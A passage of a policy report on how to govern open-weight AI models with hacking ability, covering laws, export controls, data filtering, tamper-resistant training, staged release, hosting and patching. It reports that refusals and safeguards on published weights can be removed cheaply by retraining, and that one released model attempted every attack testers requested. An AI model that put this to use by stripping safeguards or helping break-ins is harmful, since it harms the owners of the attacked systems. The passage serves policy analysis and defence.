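| White House accord | Nobody; six companies signed | Controls, outside audits, board oversight | Non-signers, including all Chinese developers | None yet |
| EU AI Act | Developers who supply systemic-risk models in the EU | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Models below the threshold, unless designated; people who remove refusals | Commission enforcement only since August 2026 |
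| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Published framework, incident reports | Smaller developers and smaller models | xAI cites the law, but its filters tested badly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Published framework, reports within 72 hours | As in California | Not yet in force |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services in China | Content control, users' rights | Copies that people run privately | Little that addresses hacking |

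### Agreements between countries

In September 2026 the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help them handle an attack whose origin is unclear, but the announcement did not oblige either country to test or withhold a model. The two governments share an interest here, since anyone can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones. As a modest next step, both could require tests before a developer publishes the weights of a strong hacking model.

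Researchers already agree on some measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends that developers test open-weight models for worst-case misuse before release, including by retraining them for harmful uses. The recommendation is not binding. The paper's contributors include people from Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

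The Wassenaar Arrangement shows how hard it is to write an international rule about hacking tools. Forty-two countries, not including China, use it to coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members decided to control products specially designed to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to steal data or change what a program does. They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments.

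When the US proposed rules to carry this out in 2015, security researchers objected that the definition also covered their work. A researcher could have needed an export licence to send a foreign software maker proof of a flaw in its product, and a multinational company could have needed one to share an exploit with its staff abroad. The US withdrew the proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In 2017 the members exempted information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. American controls took effect in 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

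The American rules came more than eight years after the agreement, while open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in months. The controls also exempt software already in the public domain, so a developer could avoid them by publishing a model or harness for free. The controls are more useful against companies that sell hacking tools. In 2016, for example, Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team.

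### Can developers make published weights harder to misuse?

A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns some dangerous material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one, the filter used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, and some filtered models withstood thousands of steps of retraining. But filtering did not work when OpenAI applied it to its open-weight model gpt-oss. A filtered model can still use a textbook or scientific paper that somebody gives it.

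Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for virology. A model can write excellent software without knowing any virology, but it must know how programs use memory, check passwords and handle errors, and this knowledge also lets it recognise when a program does these things wrongly. A developer could remove published exploits and articles about break-ins, but that would also make the model worse at defensive work, and the model might still work out an attack from what it knows about code. Casper and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking.

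Models learn hacking from practice as well as from reading. Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's improvement from post-training, so filtering the pretraining text would not have prevented it. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so someone with enough hardware could let a filtered model practise until it regained the skill. This kind of retraining is much harder in biology, where checking a design usually requires a laboratory. An attacker working on an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability, can also give the model the patch.

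Developers can also train a model to resist later alteration, for example by repeatedly simulating an attacker's retraining and adjusting the weights to make it less effective. So far this offers little protection. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have typically undone such training within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, though the best methods lasted several hundred. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 100 examples can be enough to undo it. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

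The more durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A version aimed at hacking would probably also damage the model's programming ability, one of the main things customers want from these models.

Tests that assume somebody will remove the safeguards are more practical. Before publishing the weights, the developer removes the refusals, retrains the model on hacking tasks, gives it a good harness and measures what it can do. This shows what the developer would be giving attackers, though it doesn't make the model safer. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such retraining tests before release.

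Developers increasingly have shared tools for some of this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the two companies released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and training methods, on 1 December. A related safety index tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. Z.ai could also use these tools, but nobody requires it to.

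A developer can also release a model in stages, first through its own service and later as weights. This lets it watch how people use the model while it can still change its plans. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its service for two weeks before publishing the weights. The published model attempted every attack Irregular requested. A staged release would protect people better if the developer decided in advance which test results would stop it from publishing the weights.

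Some proposals would extend the intermediate stage. The developer could publish most of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own server, so that nobody could run it without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues point out that this slows the model down, because the two parts must communicate for every token, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger.

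### Hosts, cloud providers and vendors

Most attackers need somebody else's computers to run a model as large as GLM-5.3, and a company that hosts the model can monitor its customers and close accounts even if the developer is careless.

Hosted open-weight models are also very popular. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a congressional report, which warns that such data miss private copies. If hosts became stricter, attackers would probably be among the first to switch to private copies, but that would take money and effort. They could also steal other customers' keys, as the people behind the ARTEX operation did, so hosts would need to watch for sudden changes in how a customer uses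 a model.

In 2025, the Trump administration considered a stronger version, under which American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches, according to Axios. Liability would give hosts a reason to install filters. Hosts might also drop these models altogether, which would leave fewer options for companies that need one after a break-in. An exception for vetted defenders would reduce that problem.

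Cloud providers have a harder time monitoring customers who rent a bare server and install the model themselves. A provider may know a customer's name and how much computing power they use, but not which model they are running, unless it inspects their data. Identity checks would still deter some criminals and give investigators somewhere to start.

Sites that distribute weights have less control. Hugging Face could remove versions of GLM-5.3 retrained for hacking, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms with so many models struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Researchers have developed methods for telling from the weights alone whether one model descends from another, which could help platforms find these versions. Anyone who already has a removed model can still share it elsewhere.

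Regulators could also require security vendors to verify that customers own the systems they test, as some vendors already do. Such a rule would have little effect on free programs such as ARTEX.

### Faster patching

Patching depends less than the other measures on what AI developers do. The June order required US agencies to set up a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. If the clearinghouse works, volunteer maintainers should receive fewer duplicate and mistaken reports, which were among the problems that slowed repairs during Project Glasswing.

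The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding rules for manufacturers. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The law does not cover medical devices, which have separate rules, or most products already on the market before that date, so some of the equipment that is hardest to patch will not benefit.

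The evidence for faster patching is stronger than the evidence for most rules about models. Mozilla's roughly weekly updates, for example, shorten the time in which attackers can use a published fix against people who don't have it yet. Faster updates don't stop break-ins that use stolen passwords or unreported zero-days.

### Objections to stricter rules

Restrictions on publishing weights could prevent useful research. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-leading model. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which stronger evidence of a model's safety would allow developers to publish it more openly. Most open-weight models would remain available, but researchers could lose access to the strongest ones, which may be the most important to study. Supervised access would help, but researchers would depend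 on the developer's permission.

Rules may also favour established companies. An audit that is a minor expense for OpenAI could be a serious one for a new developer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that some smaller laboratories have also complained about the unpublished American framework, while the largest companies discussed it with officials at the White House. California and New York address the cost by exempting developers with less revenue, but a small company can publish a model that is as useful to attackers as a large company's. It would be better to base the duties on a model's hacking ability and have public institutes such as CAISI and AISI do the tests for developers who can't afford them.

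National rules also have limited effect abroad. If the US restricts its own developers, more customers may turn to Chinese models, which can already cost as little as one-thirtieth as much per token as American ones. Uren argues that the US should support a good open-weight alternative. This would reduce American companies' dependence on China but would do little to prevent hacking, since attackers could keep using DeepSeek or use the new American model.

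The EU can fine a foreign developer or restrict its business in Europe. These penalties matter to a company that wants European customers, much less to one that doesn't, and not at all to a hacker who has downloaded a copy of the tool.
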